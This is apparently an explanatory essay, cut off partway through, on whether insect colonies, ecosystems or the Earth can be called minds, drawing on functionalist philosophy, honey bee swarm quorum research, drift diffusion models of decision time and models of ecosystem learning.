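# Whether an Ant Colony or a Planet Can Be Called a Mind, and How Slowly It Would Decide

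## What the question asks

For more than a century, biologists, philosophers and Earth scientists have asked whether a system of many separate living things, such as an ant colony, a forest or the whole living surface of the Earth, can have a mind. Researchers agree that groups solve problems that no member solves alone, and they call this collective intelligence. They disagree about whether "mind" is a good word for such a group, and about what to make of the slowness of some of these systems. For example, a swarm of bees may need three days to settle on a home, and the climate needs hundreds of thousands of years to recover from a shock.

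In late spring or early summer a strong honey bee colony divides. The queen leaves with about half of the workers, and the swarm, up to 10,000 bees, hangs in a cluster from a branch while a few hundred scouts search for a hollow tree. Seeley, Visscher and Passino, in *American Scientist* (2006), describe a swarm they watched over three days in July 1997. A scout that has found a site returns and performs a dance whose angle and length show where the site is, and this swarm's scouts danced for 11 sites. For the first half of the process no site stood out. By the last few hours, after about 16 hours of dancing in all, every dancing scout was advertising the same one. No bee is in charge of the decision. A swarm starts to prepare for flight once about 15 scouts are at one site together, whether or not the dancers agree. Biologists call this threshold a quorum.

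A planet can do something that looks a little like this. About 56 million years ago, a large release of carbon warmed the Earth sharply, and the climate cooled again over the next hundred thousand years or more. Rock weathering is one likely cause of the cooling. Carbon dioxide in rainwater reacts with rock, rivers carry the products to the sea, and the carbon ends up in sediment. Warmth speeds the reaction, so a warmer Earth loses carbon dioxide faster and cools. Earth scientists call this a stabilizing feedback, a process that pushes a quantity back towards its earlier value after a disturbance.

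Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Presence or absence of stabilizing Earth system feedbacks on different time scales*, looked for stabilizing feedbacks across the whole temperature record. Without them, random changes would pile up, and the typical swing in temperature would grow with the square root of the time span. Over spans of between about 4,000 and 400,000 years the swings did not grow, which is good evidence that something was damping them. Over longer spans they grew again with no sign of damping, and Arnscheidt and Rothman conclude that chance may have helped keep the planet habitable.

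The swarm and the planet both ended up in tolerable conditions after a disturbance, but the resemblance does not go much further. The swarm had 11 candidate sites and could have gone to another of them, whereas nothing in the chemistry of weathering represents a different climate that the Earth might have had.

### Three questions inside one word

Asking whether an ant colony or a planet is a mind combines three questions: whether it processes information and makes decisions, whether it is an agent, and whether it feels anything.

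In the loosest sense, a mind is a system that takes in information, keeps it, and uses it to choose what to do. The swarm fits this fairly well. Scouts bring in information about the sites, and the number of scouts at each site works as a running score that determines where the swarm goes. The Earth is a harder case. Carbon dioxide stays in the air long after the event that released it and affects what happens next, but water behind a dam also persists and has later effects, and few people would say the dam keeps information.

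A system can count as a decider without being an agent. An agent has goals, represents its surroundings, and uses those representations to pursue its goals. A swarm of bees might process information about tree hollows without having goals of its own, whether or not the individual bees have any. Philosophers also speak of group agents, whose parts are themselves agents; a court or a company is the usual example.

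Feeling is a separate matter. Philosophers say a system has phenomenal consciousness when there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to have toothache. The British magazine Prospect describes a 2019 proposal by scientists in the United States and Norway for testing the emotional state of an ant colony. Experimenters would train the colony to forage more or less when the light changed, then present an ambiguous cue and see whether the ants reacted with something like anxiety. Such a reaction would show how the colony handles uncertain signals, but it would leave open whether the colony felt anxious, unless one already thought that responding in the right ways is all there is to feeling.

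People who disagree about hive minds are sometimes answering different questions. One can consistently hold that a swarm makes decisions, is not much of an agent, and feels nothing.

### Functionalism

The view that responding in the right ways might be enough is called functionalism. It holds that something is a pain, a belief or a desire because of the job it does in the system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends in turn to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a wish for it to stop, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans a certain kind of nerve activity may do that job. If some state of silicon did it in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain too. Philosophers call this multiple realizability.

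Early functionalists expressed the idea with a machine table, a set of rules of the form "if the machine is in this state and receives this input, it gives that output and goes into that state". The American philosopher Ned Block attacks functionalism in his 1978 paper *Troubles with Functionalism*, where he illustrates the table with a machine that sells Cokes for ten cents. In its resting state, the machine releases a Coke when it receives a dime and stays in that state. If it receives a nickel, it releases nothing and moves to a waiting state. In the waiting state, it releases a Coke for a nickel, or a Coke and a nickel in change for a dime, and then returns to rest. These rules fully define the two states, which could be positions of a gear or charges in a circuit.

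Functionalists of this school thought that some vastly larger table of the same sort describes a creature that wants things, though nobody thinks the Coke machine itself wants money. The machine is also a reason to be careful with the loose sense of "mind", since it already takes in information, stores it (that it has received one nickel, for example) and uses it to determine what it does next.

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), a founding paper of functionalism, Hilary Putnam used the idea to argue against the theory that pain is a physical state of the brain. For that theory to be true, every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, must share a single physical and chemical state that never occurs in a creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam thought this hypothesis very ambitious. When animals behave alike, we have some reason to expect similar internal organization,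 but much less reason to expect the same chemistry.

If pain can occur in octopus tissue and in silicon, it is hard to see why it could not occur in a swarm of bees. Putnam noticed this difficulty and stipulated, as one of his conditions, that a creature capable of pain must not divide into parts that each have, on their own, the kind of organization that pain requires. He says openly that this is meant to rule out a swarm of bees as a single subject of pain, but he gives no argument that it isn't one.

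Block thinks that the condition fails however one reads it. If it excludes only systems whose parts are all sentient, a system with one lifeless part escapes it. If it excludes any system with a sentient part, it implies that pregnant women cannot feel pain. A third reading excludes systems whose sentient parts play a crucial role in organizing the whole. Block responds by imagining a region of space where tiny people fly ships that imitate electrons and protons. A traveller who lived there for some years, eating the local food, would come to consist mostly of such ships, and Block sees no reason to think the traveller would stop feeling pain.

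In Block's best-known example, the billion people of China are linked by radio, and each carries out one rule of the table that describes a human mind, so that together they run an artificial body for an hour. Functionalism implies that this system has the mental life of a person. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be the system, and he counts this doubt against functionalism. A convinced functionalist can accept the implication and allow a mind whose parts are people. The example doesn't settle whether real colonies have minds, because Block stipulates that the system copies a human being's organization exactly, and no ant colony does that. Functionalism allows a mind composed of insects, but biologists would have to find out whether any colony has the right sort of organization.

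### Early history

Biologists were treating the colony as a single living thing well before functionalism. In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, a 1910 lecture published in 1911, William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is a true organism and not merely similar to one. By an organism he meant a coordinated system of activities that feeds, reproduces and protects itself. He held that the queen and the winged males and females correspond to the germ line, the cells that produce the next generation, and that the sterile workers correspond to the rest of the body. Colonies also repair themselves. A well-nourished young queen who loses all her workers will rear new ones, and in a colony that loses its queen a worker will often begin to lay eggs, though she cannot fully replace the queen. Biologists now call a colony a superorganism when its members are so interdependent that it makes sense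 to treat the colony as an organism.

Wheeler claimed little for the colony's intelligence and thought its structure very simple compared with that of the ants in it. Seen whole, he said, it would look like a gigantic single-celled creature, with the nest as its shell, the queen as its nucleus and the files of workers as the threads of living matter that such a cell pushes out. He also had no patience with hidden controllers, such as the "spirit of the hive" that the Belgian writer Maurice Maeterlinck thought governed the beehive, or the entelechy, a non-physical organizing agency that the biologist Hans Driesch attributed to organisms. Wheeler wanted the entelechy "spanked and sent back to the metaphysical house-hold". He set aside the philosopher Gustav Fechner's idea that the whole Earth is an organism because it relied on too many assumptions from outside biology.

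The planetary version developed in geochemistry. Vladimir Vernadsky, the Russian scientist who gave the word "biosphere" its modern meaning, later wrote about a noosphere, from the Greek for mind. According to *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (Frank, Grinspoon and Walker, 2022), he meant the influence of collective cognitive activity on the planet. Vernadsky believed that life, from microbes to mammals, had always had some of this influence, but that it was very small until human science and industry. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin used the same word for an openly theological idea, in which evolving thought converges on God.

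According to the Gaia hypothesis, life and its surroundings together keep Earth habitable. In *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, Lovelock and Margulis (1974) wrote that the biosphere "can act as a single entity" to regulate the chemistry and acidity of its surroundings and possibly the climate. They argued that a mechanism opposing a harmful trend was not enough without a system "able to sense the trend" and control the response. Having such a system would bring the Earth close to being an agent. Rock weathering weakens the argument, because it opposes a warming trend without any separate part that detects one.

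Both later moderated their claims. Margulis, whom Frank and colleagues quote, wrote that Gaia is an emergent property of the interaction among organisms, the planet and the Sun, and not itself an organism. Lovelock (1989) admitted that the early papers had sometimes been poetic, and restated the theory as the claim that life and its material environment evolve as a single, tightly coupled process.

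The most famous ant colony with a mind is Aunt Hillary, a fictional character in Douglas Hofstadter's *Ant Fugue*, a dialogue from his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. An anteater spends his evenings in conversation with her. He draws trails in damp ground with a stick, the ants follow them, and he reads the new trail that forms as her reply. The ants are all stupid, but another character, the Tortoise, points out that nobody expects single brain cells to be intelligent either. The story barely explains how a trail could carry a sentence. *Playing HeX with Aunt Hilary* (2013) provides a working mechanism for a more modest skill. In software, interacting populations of simple ant-like creatures play a strong game of HeX, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The paper does not claim that such a population could hold a conversation.

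### The main views today

Hofstadter's comparison has since become a scientific proposal. *Ants on the brain* (University of Bristol, 2009) describes work by James Marshall and colleagues, who compared models of neurons in the primate visual cortex with models of house-hunting insect colonies. They hold that colonies could trade speed against accuracy as brains do. Other biologists argue that ecosystems learn, because natural selection changes the links between species much as experience changes the links between brain cells. Frank and colleagues argue that a planet can be intelligent once it acquires collective knowledge, applies it at planetary scale and builds it into how its systems work. Sceptics of all these proposals reply that the mechanisms already explain what these systems do, and that calling the result a mind adds nothing.

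### Decision time, relaxation time and latency

Each of these views has to include an account of speed, and people who call a large system slow may mean any of three durations.

Decision time runs from the first signal of a problem to the system's commitment to one response. For the swarm of July 1997 it was most of three days. A swarm's decision time ends at the quorum. The bees then need an hour or more to warm their flight muscles before take-off, but by then they are carrying out the decision. The end point is still a little unclear, because a swarm occasionally takes off while its scouts are dancing for rival sites. It then fails to fly away, and seems to have to settle again and go on choosing.

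Relaxation time is the time that a stabilizing feedback takes to shrink a disturbance to about 37 per cent of its size. The figure comes from the equation that Arnscheidt and Rothman use for a temperature under feedback:

dT/dt = −T/τ + aη(t)

Here T is the distance of the temperature from its steady value, τ is the relaxation time, and the last term adds random jolts scaled by the constant a. Without the jolts, the solution is T(t) = T(0)e^(−t/τ). About 37 per cent of the disturbance is left after one relaxation time, 14 per cent after two, and 5 per cent after three. In models of rock weathering, τ is 200,000 to 400,000 years, so a warming of five degrees would still be nearly two degrees after one relaxation time. Rothman, in Lab Manager, compares the process to a speeding car that slides a long way after the driver brakes.

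Latency is the time a signal takes to cross a system, and it depends on the signal. A message crosses the Earth by cable in a fraction of a second, while the ocean takes a few thousand years to adjust fully to a change in temperature.

When a decision depends on information from the far side of a system, latency sets a minimum decision time, but other steps usually take longer. A scout bee can fly home from a site 250 metres away in under a minute, yet the swarm takes days to decide because scouts have to find the sites and build up their numbers. Relaxation time has no such connection with deciding, since things that make no decisions also have one. A mug of tea cooling on a table, for example, has a relaxation time of perhaps half an hour. A planet's relaxation time of 300,000 years is therefore not evidence that it takes 300,000 years to decide. Giving the planet a decision time would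 require identifying the moment when it committed to one response, and the recovery from the warm spell of 56 million years ago contains no obvious candidate.

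## The view that an insect colony decides as a brain does

Unlike the recovering climate, a honey bee swarm commits to a decision at a moment an observer can time, and most of the steps leading up to it are visible on the surface of the cluster. Some biologists think these steps match the ones a monkey's brain uses to work out which way a pattern is moving. On their account, both systems add up noisy signals for each option until one total reaches a threshold, a process psychologists call evidence accumulation. These biologists have put their view into equations, so experiments can provide evidence against it.

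### How a swarm chooses a home

Martin Lindauer, a German zoologist, worked out the outline of how a honeybee swarm chooses a home in the 1950s. Outside his institute in Munich he saw bees dancing on a swarm without the loads of nectar or pollen that foragers carry, and he suspected that they were advertising homes. He put a dot of paint on each new dancer and wrote down the place her dance indicated. When a swarm took off, he sometimes managed to run beneath it to its new home, which was always the place the final dances had indicated.

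Seeley and Buhrman (1999), in *Group decision making in swarms of honey bees*, repeated his observations with video cameras. They glued a numbered tag to every bee in three swarms of roughly 2,400 to 3,600 bees and recorded each swarm's dancing, which totalled 12 to 16 hours. Only 2 to 4 per cent of the bees ever danced. The swarms considered 13, 5 and 11 sites (the last in July 1997), at an average distance of about two kilometres. They chose the ninth, second and seventh sites reported, respectively, so a swarm does more than take the first hollow its scouts find.

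Honey bees prefer a cavity of more than 20 litres, several metres above the ground, with a small, south-facing entrance at its floor. Each scout inspects a site herself and dances longer for a better one. A dance consists of repeated circuits, each a short waggling run and a loop back to the start. According to Seeley, Visscher and Passino's American Scientist article, a scout may perform 100 circuits or more when she first returns from a first-rate site, but only a dozen or so for a mediocre one.

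The scout then revisits the site and dances again, with about 15 fewer circuits each time, until she stops. This decline magnifies the differences in dancing between sites. A scout who opens with 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in all, while one who opens with 30 performs 30 + 15 = 45, so a threefold difference in their first dances becomes a sevenfold difference in their totals. In general, a scout who opens with N circuits performs about N(N + 15)/30, so her total grows almost as the square of the number of circuits in her first dance.

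More dancing brings more recruits, who then dance too, so the number of scouts at a good site grows faster and faster. The other sites lose support because every scout eventually gives up her site, and scouts at poor sites give up sooner. The supply of uncommitted scouts to replace them is limited, and by then most of those are following dances for the leading site. Few scouts switch sites. About 80 per cent of those that finish dancing for a site stop dancing entirely, and Seeley and Buhrman found that this contributes more to agreement among the dancers than switching does. They suggest that it prevents deadlock, since two groups of dancers might otherwise advertise rival sites indefinitely.

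Biologists long assumed that the scouts waited for this agreement before preparing the swarm for flight. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, tested this on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine. The island has hardly any trees and so hardly any natural homes for bees. They offered each swarm two good nest boxes, 250 metres away in different directions. An observer sat in a dark hut behind each box and counted the scouts through a glass wall, while microphones inside the cluster picked up piping, the high-pitched signal scouts use to tell the other bees to warm up.

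One of these swarms started piping three times in one day. Each time, at least 15 to 20 scouts had gathered at one of the boxes. On the first two occasions the dancers were split almost evenly between the two boxes, so agreement among them clearly did not set off the piping. The piping stopped once when scouts had all but deserted both boxes, and twice when storm clouds came over. A swarm can therefore back out of a decision, at least before it takes off, and reaching a quorum is less final than it first appears.

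If a quorum of scouts starts a swarm's preparations for takeoff, then spreading the scouts thinly should delay those preparations. Seeley and Visscher tested this by putting five identical boxes side by side, so that scouts who came to the same place split up among them. Four swarms took an average of 442 minutes to take off with five boxes, against 196 minutes when the same swarms had one. In one of the trials no box ever held more than ten scouts at a time, and strong piping began only after 244 minutes of dancing instead of 79. The sample was small, but all four swarms showed a marked delay. Biologists don't know how a scout senses the quorum, though she may see, smell or touch the other bees. The quorum is larger than it sounds, because scouts spend most of their time back at the cluster, and 15 bees at a site at one moment means that about 150 are visiting it.

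Piping scouts run through the cluster, pausing about every second to press against another bee and vibrate their wing muscles. The other bees respond by shivering until their flight muscles reach 33 to 35 degrees Celsius. The remaining dancers usually come to agree on one site during this warm-up, so take-offs rarely fail.

Honeybee swarms usually choose their nest sites well. On Appledore Island, Seeley and his colleagues set out four boxes of 15 litres and one of 40 litres, otherwise identical. Volume matters because a colony in a small cavity cannot store enough honey to be reasonably sure of surviving the winter. Scouts never found the large box first, but once they had found it, their numbers rose faster there than at any other box, and swarms chose it in four trials out of five. Choosing at random would produce a result that good in fewer than one in a hundred sets of five trials.

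Seeley, Visscher and Passino also built a mathematical model of a swarm and changed one scout habit at a time. With a low quorum, the swarm chose quickly but often badly. Raising the quorum made its choices slower but better, with a good balance at 15 to 20 bees. When scouts in the model cut back their dancing faster than real bees do, the swarm took longer to decide. When they cut it back more slowly, two sites often reached a quorum at once and the decision failed. The best values were close to those of real bees, and the researchers conclude that natural selection has tuned the process. That conclusion depends on the model giving the right weight to lost time and to bad homes, which is harder to check than the number of bees at a box.

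### Adding up evidence

The brain's side of the comparison comes mainly from an experiment in which a monkey watches a cloud of dots. Some of the dots drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and the monkey reports the direction by looking to that side. Neurons in a visual area called MT respond to the motion, but they fire so irregularly that a reading at any single moment would often mislead. Neurons in LIP, an area that helps control eye movements, seem to add up the MT signals over time. Firing increases in the LIP neurons for both directions, on average faster for the correct one, and the monkey looks left or right when the neurons for that direction reach a fixed level of firing.

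Adding up evidence to a threshold is also the best possible method for a simple kind of problem. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and someone has to work out which. Each head makes the first possibility 1.5 times as likely relative to the second, and each tail reverses this, so the person only needs to track how far heads are ahead of tails. If they stop as soon as either side leads by six, the odds that the leading side is right are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, and they will be wrong 8 per cent of the time. This takes about 25 tosses on average. Fixing the number of tosses in advance would take nearly 50 for the same accuracy, because the person would keep tossing even when the answer was clear early.

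The statisticians George Barnard and Abraham Wald worked out this procedure independently during the Second World War. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other method with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. When the evidence arrives continuously, as it does in a brain, the procedure turns into what psychologists call the drift diffusion model. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, write it as

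dx = A dt + c dW, starting from x = 0

where x is the evidence for one option minus the evidence for the other. The drift A is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct option, and c is the strength of the noise, which the term dW supplies as random jolts. The system decides when x reaches either +z or −z. From this it follows that

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2Az/c²))

mean decision time = (z/A) tanh(Az/c²)

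Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which climbs from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows.

When A and c are both 1, a threshold z of 1 gives an error rate of 1/(1 + e²), or 12 per cent, and a mean time of 0.76 units. Raising z to 2 lowers the error rate to 1.8 per cent and lengthens the mean time to 1.93 units. Raising it to 3 lowers the error rate to 0.25 per cent and lengthens the mean time to 2.99 units. Each increase in the threshold therefore improves accuracy less than the one before, because fewer errors remain to be removed.

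The formulas also show why some decisions have to be slow. The error rate stays fixed only if Az/c² does, and the mean time is then proportional to c²/A². Halving the difference between the two options halves A, so the same accuracy takes four times as long. Doubling the noise has the same effect. A swarm may take days to choose partly because its scouts' judgments are noisy and several sites are nearly as good as one another. If so, its slowness would be a reasonable response to a hard problem.

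### When a colony matches the best possible method

In bees, the scouts' inspections correspond to the noisy signals from MT, the number of scouts visiting each site corresponds to the activity of each group of LIP neurons, and the quorum corresponds to the level of firing at which the monkey looks. In *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues (2009) asked whether a colony could, like the drift diffusion model, achieve the shortest possible decision time for a given error rate.

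In a simple race, evidence accumulates separately for each option, and the first total to reach a threshold wins. Bogacz and colleagues show that such a race doesn't reduce to the drift diffusion model and so is not optimal. It ignores how close the runner-up is. A system that compares the totals can stop early when one option is far ahead and keep going when the two are level.

A brain could keep track of the difference by having its two groups of neurons suppress each other. Let y₁ and y₂ be the activity of the two groups, I₁ and I₂ their inputs, k the rate at which activity leaks away, and w the strength of the suppression. Leaving out the noise, the model is

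dy₁/dt = −k y₁ − w y₂ + I₁

dy₂/dt = −k y₂ − w y₁ + I₂

Subtracting one line from the other gives the equation for the difference, x = y₁ − y₂:

dx/dt = (w − k) x + (I₁ − I₂)

When w equals k, the first term vanishes and the difference accumulates at the rate I₁ − I₂, as in the drift diffusion model. The sum y₁ + y₂ settles at a speed set by k + w, so it soon stops mattering if both are large. Matching the drift diffusion model therefore requires leak and suppression to be equal and strong. If the leak is stronger, early evidence fades and the system is slow to decide. If suppression is stronger, whichever side gets ahead tends to win, whether or not it is correct.

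Colonies have both ingredients. Scouts leak away when they give up a site, and support for one site reduces support for the others because the sites compete for the same bees. (Honey bee scouts also deliver stop signals to dancers for rival sites.) Marshall and colleagues compared three models of colonies to see which could match the optimum. Adams and Atterbury (2019), in *Optimal Decision Making with Limited, Imperfect Information*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, give a clear summary of the results:

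- In a model of house-hunting rock ants, the colony reaches the optimum only if individual ants know how good both nests are, which is unrealistic.
- In a model of honey bees whose scouts must give up one site and become uncommitted before supporting another, it does not reach the optimum.
- In a model of honey bees whose scouts can switch directly from one site to the other, it reaches the optimum once no uncommitted scouts remain.

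The equations above help explain the last result. Once every scout supports one of the two sites and can only switch between them, each bee that leaves one group joins the other. A single number, the difference in size between the two groups, then describes the state of the swarm, as the optimal method requires.

Real bees don't fit this condition very well. The optimal model depends on scouts switching directly from one site to another, but Seeley and Buhrman found that direct switching plays the smaller part in reaching agreement, since most scouts for losing sites just stop dancing. A swarm also still has plenty of uncommitted scouts while its choice is taking shape. Marshall's group treated the optimality result as a set of predictions, and the University of Sheffield's *Optimal Collective Decision-Making in Social Insect Colonies* describes a three-year project, begun in 2009, that set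 out to test them with radio-tagged rock ants and honey bees. Later modelling of swarms in which rival scouts inhibit each other found much the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as in the drift diffusion model, but not the optimum.

A swarm also differs from the monkey in having to find its options. The monkey sees both possible directions from the start, whereas a swarm may discover an excellent site late. In the second of Seeley and Buhrman's swarms, scouts began to advertise a serious rival only on the last morning, when eight bees were already dancing for the site that won. Several bees danced for the rival, but it seems to have come too late to catch up. The swarm's choice between five sites therefore depended partly on when each was discovered, and the formulas for two options have no term for that.

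Marshall and Reina (2024) point out that the need to be robust, among other constraints, may keep animals from deciding optimally in any narrow sense. A swarm must cope with rain, lost scouts and sites that flood, and a rule that works adequately in all these conditions may be better for the bees than one that is perfect in a laboratory task with two options. The claim that has held up best is a more modest one, that a swarm accumulates evidence for competing options up to a threshold, and that the level of the threshold sets the balance between speed and accuracy. It remains doubtful whether a swarm does this as efficiently as the equations allow.

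### One ant and a whole colony

Honey bee swarms show that a group can choose well, but not whether it chooses better than a single member would. Biologists can make that comparison with ants of the genus *Temnothorax*, which live in small colonies, often in rock crevices. If a researcher destroys a colony's nest in the laboratory, the colony will move to a new one. A lone ant will also choose a nest when she has to, so researchers can give the same problem to one ant and to her whole colony.

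Researchers have found that colonies suffer less than lone ants from choice overload, in which decisions get worse as the number of options grows. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, looked for the reason by timing the choices of *Temnothorax rugatulus*. They compared two models developed for vertebrates. In the Tug of War model, the chooser compares the options directly, so two options take longer than one. In the Sequential Choice model, the chooser evaluates each option separately and acts as soon as any is good enough, so an extra option shortens the time. Lone ants fit the Tug of War model, and colonies fit the Sequential Choice model.

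This helps to explain why colonies cope better with many options, since different ants can assess different nests at the same time and no ant has to remember them all. But it fits poorly with the strong version of the brain comparison, because in this experiment it was the single ant that weighed the options against each other. Evaluating options side by side and acting on the first to reach a criterion is a race, and Bogacz and colleagues showed that a simple race is not optimal.

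*Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult but not when it is easy* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which lone ants and colonies chose between two nests that differed in quality by varying amounts. Colonies did better when the difference was small, and lone ants did better when it was large. The researchers attributed both results to recruitment, which pools the judgements of many ants and so helps a colony detect small differences, but can also lock it into a poor nest that a few ants happened to favour early on.

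The locking-in points to a weakness in the comparison with evidence accumulation. Every toss in the coin example gives new information, but an ant or bee led to a site by others adds to the count even if she has learned nothing new. Honey bees reduce this problem, because a recruited scout inspects the site and dances only if she finds it good enough herself. Her arrival still reflects how many bees were already dancing. The number of scouts at a site therefore depends on both its quality and its earlier popularity, and a quorum can't separate the two.

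In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) had longhorn crazy ants and human volunteers move a T-shaped load through two narrow slits, using a larger version for the humans. Both species tried it alone and in groups, and the largest ant groups had about 80 members. Ants did better in larger groups, but people did not, and human groups forbidden to speak or gesture tended to settle on the most obvious moves, which were often wrong. A single person understood the puzzle far better than any ant did, but the ant groups were persistent. Once many ants were pulling the same way, the load kept its direction for a while, and this shared motion worked as a short-term memory that helped the group get past dead ends.

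The puzzle bears on whether colonies are minds in the loose sense, because the group's shared movement preserved information that no single ant needed to hold. It does little to support the equations of the previous section, because it involves no vote between sites and no quorum.

### The objection that a simple rule in each ant is enough

A colony of the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* may be able to choose the better of two nests even if no ant compares them. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) argue that each ant could have her own fixed standard, accept any nest that seems to meet it, and otherwise keep looking. Researchers had first explained the choice partly by supposing that some ants visit both nests and compare them. They had also proposed that an ant hesitates for longer before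 recruiting to a poor nest, which gives the better nest a head start, but under the threshold rule the ants may not need to do this either.

In the computer model, each ant's standard for accepting a nest is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The poor nest has a quality of 4 and the good nest a quality of 6, and the ant misjudges each by a random amount. She accepts the good nest on 76 per cent of her visits and the poor nest on 24 per cent, and she has no memory of earlier nests. If each search is equally likely to bring her to either nest, about three-quarters of the ants end up at the good one before any recruitment, and recruitment then widens the lead.

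The model also reproduces behaviour that had looked like comparison. In earlier experiments, 79 per cent of active ants visited both nests, and 92 per cent of the ants that switched between nests recruited to the good one. For the simulated ants, which cannot compare nests, the figures were 85 and 98 per cent. The simulated ants also seem to hesitate when only a poor nest is available, because they keep rejecting it and returning until they accept it. When a good nest is also available, they find and accept it, and the difference in delay mostly disappears.

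In a new experiment, Robinson and colleagues glued tiny radio tags to 752 ants from six colonies and gave each colony one good nest, which was dark inside, and two poor, light ones. An ant that had found the good nest and then a poor one should return to the good nest if she was comparing them, but should be equally likely to go on to the other poor nest if she was following the threshold rule. Only 20 ants made the required visits before their colony reached a quorum. Eleven returned to the good nest and nine went on to the other poor one, a split consistent with chance.

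A sample of 20 is too small to be strong evidence. Even if ants went back to the better nest 70 per cent of the time, an experiment of this size would detect the preference in only about two attempts out of five. Robinson and colleagues also looked at the 13 ants that led a nestmate to a nest. Those that had found the good nest first typically led a nestmate without visiting any other nest, whereas those that had started at a poor nest typically visited a second. This favours the threshold rule, but they acknowledge that a version of the model in which ants remember and compare nests one after another makes almost the same predictions. They also cite evidence that lone *T. rugatulus* ants can compare nests that are very close together. The threshold rule is the simpler explanation and accounts for their data, but the ants may also be comparing nests.

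Robinson and colleagues argue that, if the rule is correct, the colony itself compares nests. Better nests gain supporters faster and so tend to reach the quorum first, which lets the colony identify the best of several even though no ant has tried to. A critic could conclude instead that the colony isn't really weighing its options, since none of its members does. Honey bees reach a similar result in a different way, since almost every scout that discovers a site reports it, and the quality of the site affects how long she dances.

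The reply is strong because brains work in a similar way. A single LIP neuron would be poorly suited to comparing left with right, since it either fires or doesn't. In *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017) make the same point about units that can only accept or reject an option. If the units have different thresholds, more of them will accept the best option than any other, and a majority decision will select it. They found evidence that colonies of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* choose in this way. An ant that only accepts or rejects nests is more like a neuron than an ant that compares them is, so if the threshold rule is right, the colony is more like a brain than earlier researchers supposed.

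A solitary animal with a fixed standard will do badly when every available home falls below it. A colony whose ants have different standards can still move, because some of them will accept one of the poor homes. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, a review, describes work by O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues, who found such variation in *T. albipennis* by looking at how long individual ants stayed in a nest. In their simulations, this variation allowed colonies to choose well without any ant directly comparing nests.

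Colonies can also be more consistent than their members. People choosing between two flats may change their preference when they see a third that is clearly worse than one of them, although the third should make no difference. *Temnothorax* colonies seem immune to such decoys. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the threshold rule may explain this, since an ant that judges each nest by a fixed standard cannot be swayed by the other nests. They also report that in *T. rugatulus* the colony can be immune even when individual ants are not, as long as each ant contributes little to the final choice. If so, a biologist who knew only how single ants choose would predict the colony's choice wrongly.

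## The view that ecosystems learn

Colonies that choose poor homes tend to die out, so natural selection has had a chance to improve how colonies choose. Ecosystems seldom have such a history, because a lake or forest doesn't normally reproduce as a unit. Selection acts instead on the plants, animals and microbes in it. Some biologists nevertheless think that an ecosystem can learn, because selection within each species changes the links between species the way experience changes the links between neurons.

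*What can ecosystems learn?* (Power, Watson and colleagues, 2015) puts this argument into equations. *How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) makes a wider claim about evolution, but the ecosystem version is easier to test because it predicts which links should change and how fast.

### Hebb's rule for species

Power and colleagues start from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists have used since the 1920s to describe species that affect each other's numbers. For competing species, the equation is

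dxᵢ/dt = (mᵢxᵢ/kᵢ)(kᵢ + Σⱼ ωᵢⱼxⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the density of species i, mᵢ is its fastest growth rate, and kᵢ is its carrying capacity, the density it would reach alone. The number ωᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i. Each species limits its own growth, so ωᵢᵢ is −1, and the other effects are zero or negative because the species compete for resources such as light and phosphate.

Suppose that a mutant plant of species i roots a little deeper, and so suffers less from species j. If the mutation shifts ωᵢⱼ towards zero by a small amount g, the mutant's growth rate rises by (mᵢ/kᵢ)gxⱼ. The gain is proportional to xⱼ, since avoiding a rare competitor is worth little. Mutants of this kind also turn up more often when species i is common. If μ is the rate at which they arise, selection weakens the competition at the speed

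vᵢⱼ = (mᵢ/kᵢ)gμxᵢxⱼ

In 1949 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active together. Modellers write the change in the connection's strength as Δωᵢⱼ = rxᵢxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the neurons' activities and r is a learning rate. The ecosystem formula has the same form, with (mᵢ/kᵢ)gμ in place of r. In the ecosystem the link between two species is negative and becomes less negative, which has the same effect as strengthening a positive link. Species that have been abundant together become more likely to be abundant together again.

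None of this requires selection for the good of the community. A mutant that harmed a competing species would help every member of its own species equally, so it would gain no advantage over the others.

The rule alone would make competition weaken everywhere, so Power and colleagues add a trade-off. They hold each species' total competition constant, because a plant that roots deeper to avoid one neighbour runs into another. When competition between frequent companions falls, competition with the other species has to rise.

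### A community of four species

Suppose a model ecosystem has four plant species, A, B, C and D. In wet periods, A and B have carrying capacities of 10.6, and C and D have 9.4. In dry periods, these values are swapped. At first, every species competes equally with every other at a strength of 0.6 (ω = −0.6), and the equations give densities of about 5 for the favoured pair and 2 for the other.

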